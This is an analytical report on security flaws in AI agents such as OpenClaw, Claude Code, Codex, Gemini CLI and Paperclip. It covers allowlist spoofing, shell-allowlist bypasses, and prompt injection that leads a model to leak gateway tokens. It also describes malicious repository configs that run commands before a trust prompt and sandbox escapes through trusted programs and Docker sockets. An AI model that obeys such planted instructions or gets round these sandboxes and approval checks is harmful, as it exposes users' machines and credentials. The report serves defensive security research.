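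A correlation from a handful of systems could easily mislead. In their April edition, Barbaste and colleagues noticed that the two largest of their eight harnesses were also the two with sandboxes for all major operating systems, and asked whether size and sandboxing went together. The pattern did not hold after they added three more harnesses, since Hermes and OpenCode are both very large and have no such sandbox. A convincing study of code size and vulnerabilities would need many more agents, a similar amount of searching in each, and a count of reachable lines instead of total lines.

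## What 470 OpenClaw security advisories show

*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenClaw had 629 reviewed security advisories on GitHub in September 2026, more than any other project. No other agent has such a detailed public record of its guards failing. *A Systematic Taxonomy of Security Vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the interface at fault. For some flaws, it also compares the code before and after the repair to identify what the developers had wrongly assumed.

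### From a chat message to a command

Suppose Ana is away from her desk and asks her OpenClaw agent over Telegram whether a report is in her Downloads folder. Her message passes through four parts of the system:

1. The Telegram adapter compares the sender with an allowlist of people who may use the agent. OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each of about fifteen messaging services.
2. The gateway, a server to which the other parts connect, puts the message in a queue. It also authenticates every program that connects and keeps track of commands that are waiting for approval.
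3. The agent runtime builds a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and the text of any skills, and sends it to the model. The model requests a command that lists the folder. The runtime can read files and fetch web pages itself, but it returns this command to the gateway.
4. The gateway forwards the command to the node host, a privileged process on Ana's computer. The node host checks the command against an allowlist, looks up whether Ana has approved it, and runs it.

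If Ana has turned on the sandbox, commands run in a Docker container. Otherwise they run directly on her computer. The gateway and the runtime fit Li and colleagues' description of OpenClaw as a single long-running process, but the node host is a separate program that connects to the gateway through a WebSocket.

Skills enter at the third step, from a public registry called ClawHub or from a local folder. The runtime gives their text the same authority as instructions from the operator, the person who runs the agent.

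The adapter controls who may talk to the agent, the gateway controls which programs may connect, and the node host controls which commands may run. No single check covers the whole route from a Telegram message to the shell. Suwansathit and colleagues see this as OpenClaw's main structural weakness, because the code at each interface tended to treat its input as coming from a trusted source.

### Where the flaws were

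The study divides OpenClaw into ten interfaces. An earlier version covered the 190 advisories filed by 25 February, so the two can be compared.

| Interface | By 25 February | By 15 April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | 40 (21%) | 121 (26%) |
| Channel input (the messaging adapters) | 35 (18%) | 119 (25%) |
| Command policy (allowlist and approvals) | 46 (24%) | 77 (16%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21%) | 69 (15%) |
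| Container boundary | 17 (9%) | 39 (8%) |
| Skills and plugins | 7 (4%) | 28 (6%) |
| Model context | 5 (3%) | 11 (2%) |
| Others | 0 | 6 (1%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

"Others" covers the host operating system, the connection to the model provider and messages between agents. The February figure for tool dispatch is the sum of the subtotals for file and process tools (30) and browser tools (10).

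About half of the advisories in the April total concern the gateway and the messaging adapters. A coding agent that runs as one local process has neither, so it cannot have these flaws. This supports the idea that the runtime model matters a great deal for security, although such an agent may have other flaws that fewer people have looked for.

Command policy had the most advisories in February but was third by April. Of the 280 advisories added in those seven weeks, 165 (59%) concerned the gateway or the adapters, compared with 39% of the first 190. Researchers may have moved on to other parts of the program, since OpenClaw's code is unlikely to have changed enough to explain the shift. The percentages therefore partly reflect where people were looking.

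Suwansathit and colleagues still base their close analysis of individual flaws on the February collection, so the subtotals below cover the first 190 advisories unless a later date appears.

### Names that senders can change

In 13 of the 35 February advisories about messaging adapters, the vulnerability arose because the adapter compared its allowlist with a name that the sender could choose.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, gives each account a permanent ID and a display name that its owner can change at any time. OpenClaw's adapter accepted a match on either. Translated from TypeScript into Python and simplified, the check looked like this:

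```python
def sender_allowed(sender_id, display_name, allowlist):
    return sender_id in allowlist or display_name in allowlist
```

If the allowlist contained `ana`, any other user of the same Nextcloud service could change their display name to `ana` and give instructions to the agent. The developers fixed this by removing the display name from the function:

```python
def sender_allowed(sender_id, allowlist):
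    return sender_id in allowlist
```

The Telegram adapter had the same flaw with usernames. An automated test even checked that a username on the allowlist let a sender through, so the tests passed despite the flaw. The developers kept the test but reversed its expected result. Telegram usernames are especially risky because a person can give one up and a stranger can then register it.

Removing usernames would have locked out people whose allowlists relied on them, so the developers also wrote a repair command that replaces each username with the account's permanent number. The command looks up who currently holds the username on Telegram, so if a stranger has taken it over, the command adds the stranger's number to the allowlist.

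Similar errors appeared in the adapters for Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and others, because each adapter had its own code for recognising senders. With a shared identity check, the developers would have had to get this right only once. Ten more advisories concerned adapters that accepted incoming messages without properly verifying the cryptographic signature that shows which service sent them. In the adapter for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, skipping the check was a documented option that the developers described as "less secure".

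OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), the public record of the Nextcloud Talk flaw, rates it critical, with a severity score of 9.3. The record also lists the flaw as being in an optional plugin that users install separately, so most people who ran OpenClaw were never exposed to it. The score measures the flaw's severity for people who have the plugin and doesn't account for how many do.

Permanent identifiers do not fully solve the problem. According to the NixOS security tracker, OpenClaw versions from 2026.3.22 until 2026.6.6 accepted a WhatsApp group's ID in an allowlist meant for trusted senders. A group ID may be stable, but it identifies a conversation rather than a person, so people with less authority could pass a check meant for someone with more.

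### Commands judged by their text

The text of a command doesn't reliably show what the command will do, which is a problem for the node host's allowlist, as it was for OpenCode's shell parser. Between 22 and 24 February, OpenClaw's developers patched three ways around the allowlist, each of which exploited a different feature of Unix systems.

One flaw was in how OpenClaw's parser handled line breaks. A shell joins two lines when the first ends in a backslash, but the parser treated the backslash and line break as an ordinary escaped character. It could therefore miss a second command nested inside an approved one.

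Another involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many standard tools, including a shell. When a user chose "always allow" for a command run through BusyBox's shell, OpenClaw stored the location of BusyBox itself, so the approval covered any other command the agent ran through the same shell.

The last flaw involved abbreviated options. Many command-line tools accept a shortened option name if it is unambiguous. OpenClaw blocked a dangerous `sort` option when the command spelled it out in full but allowed a shortened form. OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 (high).

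These flaws did not affect every installation. The line-break flaw, for example, matters only where the operator has opted in to allowlist mode, according to GCVE's *GHSA-9868-VXMX-W862* (2026). It exposed only people who had tried to restrict their agent and were relying on the restriction.

Each patch closed one gap without changing the approach, and similar flaws kept appearing. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026), published in June, describes a bypass that combined several shell options into one. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) described a check that approved a command before the shell expanded part of it into additional words, so a harmless-looking argument could become the name of a file to open. The July flaw again affected only installations that approve commands automatically from a list.

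OpenClaw had similar problems with files and network addresses. Of the 30 February advisories about file and process tools, 8 were path traversal flaws. Some of these came from checking a path before resolving its symbolic links, a mistake that the second version of `read_file` avoids with `realpath`. Another 7 concerned a filter meant to stop the agent from contacting internal network addresses. The same address can be written in several valid ways, and the filter recognised only some of them. A check is reliable only if it examines the file, address or command that the system will actually use.

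### An address supplied by the model

OpenClaw gives the model a tool for communicating with the gateway. The tool's `gatewayUrl` argument can specify which gateway to contact, and before February's repairs it accepted any address. OpenClaw sends an access token when it opens the connection. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that an attacker who influenced the tool call could have directed the connection to their own server and collected the token. The repaired code accepts only the local gateway or a remote one that the operator has configured.

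The official description is much less alarming. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) rates the flaw 7.6 and describes the usual result as a failed connection attempt. The caller must already be able to use the tool, which in a typical installation means an authenticated operator or trusted automation. The flaw is therefore "not a drive-by issue" for strangers on the internet. Suwansathit and colleagues infer that a token can be stolen from the way the connection begins, but the record does not mention this.

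Much of the disagreement is about who makes the tool call. An operator with full access already gains little by stealing a token. But the model also makes tool calls, and its input may include a stranger's email. If the model's output counts as attacker-influenced, so does every argument in it, including an address that the developers expected only an operator to supply.

Suwansathit and colleagues cite a different advisory for this flaw, apparently by mistake. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) concerns OpenClaw's web control page, which took the gateway address from a link and connected automatically. If a user who had logged in clicked a malicious link, the page sent the stored token to the attacker. The attacker could then change the agent's security settings and run commands. The attack worked even when the gateway accepted only local connections, because the user's browser carried it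 out. The developers fixed this in version 2026.1.29, two weeks before dealing with the similar mistake in the tool.

The container settings had much the same problem. OpenClaw copied a list of shared folders from its configuration into the command that starts Docker without checking the list. A malicious plugin, or an agent able to change the configuration, could have used this to share Docker's control socket with the container. A program with access to that socket can start new containers that reach the entire host, so the sandbox would no longer protect it.

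This repair added 691 lines and removed 6, whereas the Nextcloud Talk repair mainly deleted code. OpenClaw had relied on Docker's safe defaults and had no code to enforce them.

The new code refuses particular folders, such as those that hold system settings. Developers have to update lists of forbidden items as the program changes. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) describes a failure to do so in another part of OpenClaw, where the developers had a list of settings that the model must not change. They did not keep the list current as the program gained new settings, so the model could change some that should have been protected. That flaw, published in May, has a severity of 8.8.

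### How flaws combined into remote code execution

Suwansathit and colleagues used the February patches to reconstruct an attack that passes through several interfaces:

1. Text under the attacker's control leads the model to call the gateway tool with the address of the attacker's server.
2. OpenClaw connects to that server and sends its access token.
3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the real gateway as an operator, then sends a request that adds a program to the node host's list of approved commands.
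4. The node host runs the newly approved program with the user's privileges.

The third step worked because the gateway handled changes to the approval rules like any other operation on the node host. Any operator who could request a command could also change which commands needed approval. The developers removed that route and separately restricted the addresses that the tool accepts. Either change alone breaks this chain.

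According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the chain turned flaws of moderate or high severity into remote code execution by an unauthenticated attacker. The public records support a more limited claim. The advisory that the study cites for the third step is rated critical on its own in GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026). It also describes a slightly different flaw, in which a caller could mark its own request as already approved and the node host would accept it. The caller had to be logged in to the gateway.

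"Unauthenticated" is therefore accurate only in the sense that the attacker might start without a token and obtain one along the way. The attacker would also need to reach the gateway over the network, which is harder if the gateway accepts only local connections.

Even so, the chain shows a problem with handling advisories one at a time. A flaw that requires a valid token may seem less urgent until another flaw leaks tokens, and the first flaw's severity score does not account for the second. OpenClaw's developers have acknowledged this kind of interaction. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) covers two issues that are worse together. The gateway allowed authenticated callers to create and control agent sessions, and some client programs could approve requests for risky tools with too little user involvement.

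### Attacks that produce few advisories

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model's context, even though prompt injection is the best-known threat to agents. In some of those from the February collection, OpenClaw put Slack channel descriptions, log headers or folder names into the prompt. The developers had treated this text as information and had not considered that someone might write an instruction there.

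Another advisory concerned agent sessions that recorded messages from other sessions in the same way as messages from the user. An attacker who influenced one agent could therefore give orders to others with the user's apparent authority. The developers now label messages between sessions with their origin.

The low number probably reflects what advisories cover more than how common prompt injection is. When a model follows an instruction on an ordinary web page that the user asked it to read, there may be no faulty line of code to report.

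Malicious skills can be missing from the record for a similar reason. One skill on ClawHub claimed to retrieve financial data from Yahoo and told users to first install a "required" program, which was malware with versions for Windows and macOS. The agent could present these instructions as legitimate, and a user who followed them would run the malware outside all of OpenClaw's command checks. The attack did not depend on a coding error, and someone reported it as an ordinary GitHub issue rather than an advisory. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes others that followed, including two that steal data from Macs.

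The advisory count may thus omit malicious skills that people can download, while including flaws that no attacker is known to have used. For example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the June bypass with combined shell options when it assessed that flaw.

### From advisory counts to risk

The published totals for OpenClaw depend on the date and the counting method.

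| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 February | 190 | Advisories in the first version of the study |
| 15 April | 470 | Advisories in the revised study |
| 30 April | 535 | Advisories published by the project |
| 15 May | 602 | Published advisories that Zhang and colleagues collected |
| 23 September | 629 | Advisories that GitHub had reviewed |

Zhang and colleagues used 446 of their 602 to build a benchmark for tools that search for flaws. The September figure covers only advisories that GitHub's staff had checked, so more than 27 new ones may have appeared in four months. New flaws were still being reported. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), published three days after Segal and colleagues took their count, describes a missing authorisation check in the Slack adapter.

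The number of advisories varies widely between databases. In *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, Gooding (2026) reported that the project had published over 200 advisories on GitHub within three weeks of going viral, but that only some had numbers in the international CVE catalogue. Duplicates, on the other hand, inflate the count. The line-break flaw received a second advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-xrgv-34cc-q765* (2026), which the database later marked as withdrawn.

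These differences are large enough to reverse the comparison with nanobot. With the programs and line counts unchanged, counting 470 advisories instead of Li and colleagues' 100 or so gives OpenClaw about 1.1 flaws per thousand lines of code, which is higher than nanobot's rate.

The totals also reflect how hard people have searched for flaws. OpenClaw's founder reports in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The founder attributes much of the interest to the project's fame, saying a published flaw in OpenClaw is "a career trophy" for a researcher.

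The maintainers rejected 95 of the 109 reports that GitHub listed as critical (87%), compared with about 54% of the rest. They have an interest in rejecting reports about their own software, but other evidence also suggests that many security reports about OpenClaw are unreliable. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) examined 358 security-related issues on OpenClaw's GitHub page, a separate collection from the advisories, and kept 180 as concrete reports of a security problem.

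Whether a report is valid can also depend on what the software is supposed to protect. OpenClaw's maintainers assume one trusted person per agent. For instance, they reject reports that plugins can execute code, because plugins are meant to do that. Anyone who shares an agent with other people also shares its tools, which the founder describes as intended. A company that gives one agent to a whole department may be exposed to problems that OpenClaw's developers do not count as vulnerabilities.

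Integrations raise the total in a way that can mislead, because the 13 sender-check advisories record much the same mistake in different adapters. If the developers had put the faulty check in a shared function, they might have published only one advisory, but every messaging service would have been vulnerable at once. With separate checks, Ana would have been exposed only through the services she had connected. Separate checks led to more advisories and gave the developers more chances to make the mistake, but they also limited each mistake to one service.

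OpenClaw's founder writes that the project has moved functions from its core into plugins to shrink the attack surface. This could reduce the risk for people who install few plugins, but the number of advisories might not fall, because flaws in optional plugins still count. Risk also depends on which versions people are running. Li and colleagues cite scans that found more than 30,000 internet-facing OpenClaw installations with significant security problems, and an advisory count doesn't measure how many of their owners have since upgraded.

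The surge in OpenClaw advisories was part of a wider increase across GitHub. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories across the site for 2026 by 23 September, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw accounted for 6% of the 2026 total. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, had the next-longest list, with 421 advisories, while most of the projects they examined had only one. TensorFlow's high count does not necessarily mean that it is more dangerous than projects with fewer advisories.

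The 470 advisories are therefore better evidence about how guards fail than about how OpenClaw compares with other agents. New flaws appeared in both the sender checks and the command allowlist months after the first repairs, which suggests that patching individual flaws doesn't easily remove the underlying mistakes. The advisories are less useful for comparing agents because an agent without a command allowlist, such as Pi in its default setup, can't receive advisories about bypassing one.

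## Flaws reported in other coding agents and agent platforms

Many agents share OpenClaw's weak points. Since 2025, security researchers have reported flaws in a wide range of coding agents and in agent platforms, which are servers that run agents for a group of people. Some of these flaws require the model to follow a planted instruction. Others let an attacker's program run before the model receives any prompt, and would be just as dangerous in a developer tool without AI. The reports also cover closed-source products such as Claude Code and the Cursor editor, which are useful comparisons because they had the same kinds of flaws as the open-source agents.

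### Programs that run before the user can refuse

Suppose a colleague sends Ana a project as a zip file, and she opens the folder in a coding agent. Before she types anything, the agent runs `git status` to learn which files have changed. Git reads the project's settings from `.git/config`, including `core.fsmonitor`, which can hold a command that Git runs to find changed files faster. An attacker who prepared the zip file could have put any command there, and it would run with Ana's permissions.

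In September 2026, Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line agents. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the command ran outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. Four of the flaws still worked when Manifold retested them on 1 September.

| Agent | When the command could run | Status on 1 September 2026 |
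| --- | --- | --- |
| goose | When the user started a code review | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex CLI | While Codex collected information about the repository | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor (closed source) | During a background Git call | Fixed |
| Claude Code (closed source), at startup | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `ultrareview` command | During a background Git call | Unpatched |
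| Hermes | Before the user accepted the trust prompt | Unpatched |
| Qwen Code | Before the user logged in | Unpatched |
| Grok Build | On the first keystroke | Unpatched |

The permission checks in these agents cover tools, which the model requests. The harness's own code starts the background Git call, so those checks don't apply to it. In goose, a general-purpose open-source agent, the function that builds Git commands for a code review did not remove the repository's own settings. OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026), published in August, reports that the attacker's command ran before goose had contacted a model. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would therefore not have prevented this, and a count of the agent's tools would have missed this path.

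The flaw also predates coding agents. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* reports that attackers could use `git status` to bypass the trust prompt in versions of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and JetBrains editors from 2021.

An attacker has to deliver the project in an unusual way, as files in an archive or on a shared drive, for example, because an ordinary `git clone` doesn't copy the source repository's `.git/config`. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), an independent database's entry for the Codex flaw, lists an EPSS score (a standard estimate of the chance of exploitation) below 1%, and the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities did not include the flaw. But colleagues and consultants often share projects as files, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*.

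In November 2025, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that no longer ran `git status` before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Manifold found that the earlier behaviour had returned in a version from June 2026. A fix that depends on the order of startup steps breaks if someone adds a Git call before the prompt. Manifold recommends that developers disable `core.fsmonitor` in every background Git call, as in `git -c core.fsmonitor=false status`.

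Even that covers only one setting. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes a flaw in Codex's desktop app in which Git ran an attacker's program through a filter, a different setting that processes file contents. The user only had to open the folder. This flaw is rated 9.8 for severity and the `core.fsmonitor` flaw 7.3, although both require the user to open a prepared repository and give the attacker that user's permissions.

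### Automated runs with nobody to ask

Developers also run agents with no user present. For example, a GitHub project can automatically start an agent to review each proposed change. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, so the agent regularly works in a folder that holds a stranger's files.

Google's open-source Gemini CLI had two flaws in this situation, both covered by OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an advisory from 24 April with the maximum severity of 10.0. The first was that Gemini CLI trusted every folder in automated runs. When a user was present, it asked whether to trust a folder before loading settings from it. In an automated run, Gemini CLI would load environment variables that a stranger had put in the project's `.gemini/` folder, which could lead to the stranger's code running without any involvement from the model.

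The second flaw affected Gemini CLI's `--yolo` mode, which approves tool calls automatically. In this mode, Gemini CLI ignored limits on which shell commands could run, so an operator who had permitted only `echo`, which just prints text, had in effect permitted every command. To exploit this, an attacker had to get the model to request a harmful command, perhaps through the text of a bug report.

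A better model reduces the risk from the second flaw, but the first can be exploited regardless of the model. The single score of 10.0 does not reflect this difference.

Version 0.39.1 fixed both. Automated runs now load a folder's settings only if the workflow's owner has declared the folder trusted, and the limits on tools also apply in `--yolo` mode. Google warned that some existing workflows would stop working properly until their owners changed them. Owners can restore the old behaviour by setting `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to true. Google asks owners of workflows that handle strangers' files to read its hardening guidance first, but an owner who sets the variable without doing so could be exposed again.

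### What the user agrees to by trusting a folder

Even when a trust prompt appears in time, it may be unclear what the user has agreed to. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) tested what a project can do in Codex and Claude Code after the user has trusted it but before they have typed anything.

Codex skips each hook, a command that runs at a set point in a session, until the user has reviewed the hook's definition. This review doesn't cover the contents of any script the hook runs. Ana's permanent approval of `npm run build` had the same weakness. A project can also list a local MCP server, which Codex started as soon as the project opened, without a second review. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change where the computer looks for programs, so the agent's own Git call ran a program from the project. Both programs ran without a reply from the model.

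Attackers already use project files in this way. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. Visual Studio Code then ran tasks from those projects. Datadog also cites three malicious packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran every time the developer reopened the project. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a file that posed as part of a coding challenge and downloaded an attacker's code.

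Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra of Google sort the files that influence an agent into those that execute, instruct, connect or extend. An instruction file works only if the model follows it, but the other kinds can take effect through ordinary software. For example, they found two settings files that redirected Claude Code's requests from Anthropic to an outside company's server, which could have collected the user's prompts and source code.

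Vendors and researchers disagree about whether code that runs after a trust prompt is a flaw. When Adversa AI reported a case in Claude Code, Anthropic declined the report, saying that a user who trusts a folder consents to its whole configuration. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* confirmed the same behaviour in Gemini CLI and in the command-line versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic has a point, because developers do want a project's configuration to start things for them. But the consent isn't very informed. Datadog notes that a reviewer has to find every possible hiding place in a project, because an attacker needs only one.

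The dispute also affects the public record, because a vendor has no reason to publish an advisory about behaviour it regards as intended. Anthropic did accept a report of a flaw that worked without the user's consent. Corgea's *Claude Code* explains that the agent decided whether to trust a folder partly from a file inside the repository. A malicious repository could use that file to pose as a folder the user had already trusted, and its hooks then ran without a prompt. The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder.

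Codex CLI once had a similar fault that did depend on the model. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (September 2025) reports that versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could base the sandbox's boundary on a working folder the model supplied. If the model named a folder outside the project, the sandbox allowed writing there, though it still blocked network access. In both cases, the guard ran but relied on information an attacker could influence.

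### Files that another program acts on

In December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 flaws in AI-powered development environments (IDEs), naming the collection IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) lists Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Roo Code and Cline among the affected products, which include both open and closed source, and reports that 24 of the flaws had CVE numbers. The attacks combined prompt injection with legitimate editor features to steal data or run code.

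Suppose Ana's agent can edit files in her project freely but needs her approval to run a command. A settings file in the same project names the program her editor uses to check her code for errors. If a planted instruction leads the agent to change that setting, the editor will run the attacker's program the next time it checks her code. Ana is never asked to approve this, because the agent only edited a file and the editor ran the program.

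Editors have worked this way for years, which was reasonably safe while the people who wrote a project's settings could already run commands on the computer. That no longer holds when an agent reads text from strangers and can edit the settings. These flaws therefore require both a model and an ordinary editor feature, while the Git flaws require only the feature.

A sandboxed agent can still affect the system outside its sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings from Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran or loaded. In Cursor, an extension for Python ran a program that the agent had modified inside the project. In another finding, agents could reach Docker's control socket and use Docker to do work that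 the sandbox forbade. An OpenClaw container could also gain access to Docker's control socket.

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this kind of hand-off, so they benefit if it seems important. The vendors' responses mostly support their findings. Five of the seven led to fixes. Google accepted the two about Antigravity as valid but lowered their priority because it considered them hard to exploit.

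The second program can also be the agent itself, in a later session. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* describes a flaw in which Codex could follow a repository's instructions and run a Git command that writes files, without asking the user. The command could change Codex's configuration, and Codex might start an attacker's MCP server when it next loaded that configuration. The attack required the model to comply with the repository's instructions, and on macOS and Linux the default sandbox could still prevent the write.

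### Servers that accept anyone's request

Paperclip is an open-source platform for running many agents, organised into "companies" with their own tasks and settings. An agent's configuration can include a command, which the Paperclip server runs when someone wakes the agent. This is a normal feature, but anyone who can create and wake an agent can use it to run programs on the server. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, August 2026) describes three flaws, two of which let strangers do this.

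| Flaw and severity | Source of the request | Missing guard | Operation reached | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-41679 (10.0) | Anyone who could reach the server and register | Administrator check on importing a company | Running commands on the server | 2026.416.0 |
| GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j (8.3) | Anyone who could reach the server | Login or company check on several routes | Reading data and internal instructions | 2026.416.0 |
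| GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7 (9.6) | A website that a developer visited | Check of the host name in local requests | Running commands on the developer's computer | 0.3.1 |

The first flaw arose because Paperclip required an administrator to create a company directly but not to import one from a file, even though the file could define agents and their commands. An attacker could register without confirming an email address, request a long-lasting access key and approve their own request. They could then use the key to import a company containing a malicious agent and wake it. The developers fixed the flaw by requiring an administrator for imports too. The version number suggests that they released the fix on 16 April 2026, almost four months before Layani's account.

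The second flaw came from checking for a login separately in each route. Layani explains that Paperclip labelled a request without a login as having "no actor" and passed it on, relying on each route's code to reject it. If a developer forgot the check, anyone could use the route without logging in. The harm was limited in places. For example, an attacker could read the records of another company's agent run only if they knew the run's identifier.

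The third flaw affected developers who ran Paperclip on their own computers. In that mode, the server accepted only local connections and treated each one as coming from the administrator. An attacker could reach the server through DNS rebinding, in which a website's name points first to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's computer. Because the name stays the same, the browser lets the attacker's page communicate with the local server. The fixed version rejects requests addressed to an unfamiliar host name.

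OpenCode made much the same mistake. Before version 1.0.216, its server did not check who was connecting. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (January 2026) describes a server that started automatically and let any program on the computer, or any website the user visited, run shell commands. The flaw's severity score is 8.8. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-22812*, the finder emailed the developers in November 2025 and received no response. OpenClaw and nanobot also had local listeners that web pages could reach, so at least four open-source projects have had this problem.

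These server flaws don't depend on a model, and any developer tool with an unprotected local server could have them. An agent's server is an especially good target, though, because it is designed to run commands. Paperclip also had a flaw closer to prompt injection. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41208*, an agent could edit its own configuration, including a command that the server later ran. An attacker needed an agent's access key, or perhaps only enough influence over the agent to make it edit the configuration.

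### Many reports, few CVE numbers

*Bad Vibes* (Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, 2026) gives good reason not to compare agents by how often they appear in cases like these. The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for command injection, unsafe file access and sandbox escapes in coding agents. They had made at least 81 reports to vendors when they stopped counting, but those reports had led to only 18 CVE numbers, including some still reserved for later publication.

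The gap between reports and CVE numbers differs greatly between products. Adding up their three categories gives 14 reports and 3 CVE numbers for Claude Code, 13 and 3 for Cursor, and 10 and none for Codex. Someone who looked only at the CVE numbers from this research would have thought Codex had no reported flaws. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say the large vendors mostly fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign numbers. Even the Gemini CLI advisory, with a severity of 10.0, received its CVE number only later. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the number as CVE-2026-12537.

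The number of reports isn't a good measure of safety either, because it depends on how hard people searched, as with OpenClaw's advisories. Researchers also rarely list the agents in which they found no flaws. Marzouk told The Hacker News that several of the IDEsaster attacks worked on every AI development environment tested. This is strong evidence that the problem is widespread among popular products, but we can't use it to estimate a rate for agents in general.

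An agent with no reported flaws may be well built, but it's also possible that nobody has examined it or that its developers fixed a flaw without announcing it. Manifold said it found the Git problem in more agents than the seven it named, so absence from its list isn't a sign of safety. OpenAI credited three unrelated research groups for its Git advisories, which suggests that such flaws are not hard to find once people look. To estimate how common they are, researchers would have to run the same search on a large set of agents and publish every result, including those for agents in which they found nothing.

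## Finding flaws with static analysis

Researchers who want to run the same search on many agents need an automatic method that takes little setup for each one, and static analysis comes closest. A static analyser reads source code without running it and reports places that look unsafe. It can go through thousands of files in minutes, including code that a test might never trigger. But it works only from the source code, and much of the data that matters in an agent comes from a model.

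### Patterns, queries and taint tracking

There are several ways an analyser could find the missing folder check in the first version of `read_file`.

Semgrep, a widely used analyser, matches patterns in code. It parses the code into a tree of calls, arguments and assignments and compares parts of the tree with a template, so spacing and comments make no difference. A rule might flag any function that calls `os.path.join` and `open` but not `os.path.commonpath`. This rule flags the first version of `read_file` and accepts the second. It would also flag a safe version in which the developer moved the comparison into a helper called `check_inside`, because the rule's author didn't know that name.

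CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, first turns the program into a database that records which functions exist, what each one calls and where each variable gets its value. An auditor then writes queries, such as "find every function that joins a path and calls none of these checks". A query can also follow the recorded calls from one function into another.

Taint tracking follows the data itself. The auditor lists the sources where untrusted data enters, the sinks where it could do harm, and the sanitisers that make it safe. These correspond closely to attacker-influenced data, privileged operations and guards. The analyser marks data from a source as tainted, carries the mark through assignments and calls, and reports any tainted value that reaches a sink without passing a sanitiser:

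```python
name = request["file"]               # source: tainted
full = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)    # still tainted
open(full).read()                    # sink: report
```

If a line in between set `name` to `"README.md"`, the taint would end there and the analyser would report nothing. A rule that looked only for `os.path.join` followed by `open` would still flag the code.

### ClawAudit's rules for agents

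Zhang and colleagues wrote a set of rules called ClawAudit for their audit of OpenClaw. They derived its five categories from STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They left out repudiation, which concerns audit logs, and denial of service, which usually shows only when a program is running. They split tampering in two because a check that makes text safe for a prompt does not make a command safe for a shell.

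| Category | STRIDE threat | What the guard should establish | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt handling | Tampering | The text can safely join trusted instructions | 3 | 4 |
| Tool and skill execution | Tampering | The value can safely go to a shell or loader | 5 | 3 |
| Permission and isolation | Elevation of privilege | The action stays within its folder, sandbox or size limit | 14 | 12 |
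| Network and communication | Information disclosure | The address, log line or error message is safe to send | 13 | 7 |
| Authentication and authorisation | Spoofing | The caller may use this function | 9 | 4 |

Three further Semgrep rules cover scripts injected into web pages, for a total of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries.

Most of the rules look for a risky operation with no guard in the same function. Translated into Python and simplified, the query for path traversal works like this:

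```python
def flags(call):
    risky = contains_any(call.argument_names,
                         ["user", "input", "filename", "target"])
    guarded = calls_any(call.enclosing_function,
                        ["startsWith", "realpath", "isInside"])
    return call.name == "path.join" and risky and not guarded
```

The real lists are longer, but the query still treats a value as attacker-controlled based on the variable's name. It would flag a JavaScript version of `read_file` if the argument were called `filename`, but miss the same flaw if the argument were called `file`. It would also flag a harmless constant called `targetFolder`. The guard list is just as rough, because it accepts any call to `startsWith`, including the faulty check that would admit `/home/ana/project-old`.

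### Recall on advisories the rules had not seen

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules on their benchmark of 446 OpenClaw advisories, each with a fix they could find that changed JavaScript or TypeScript code. For each advisory, they downloaded the changed files as they were just before the fix. They wrote the rules using the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026, then ran them once on the 217 published from that date on.

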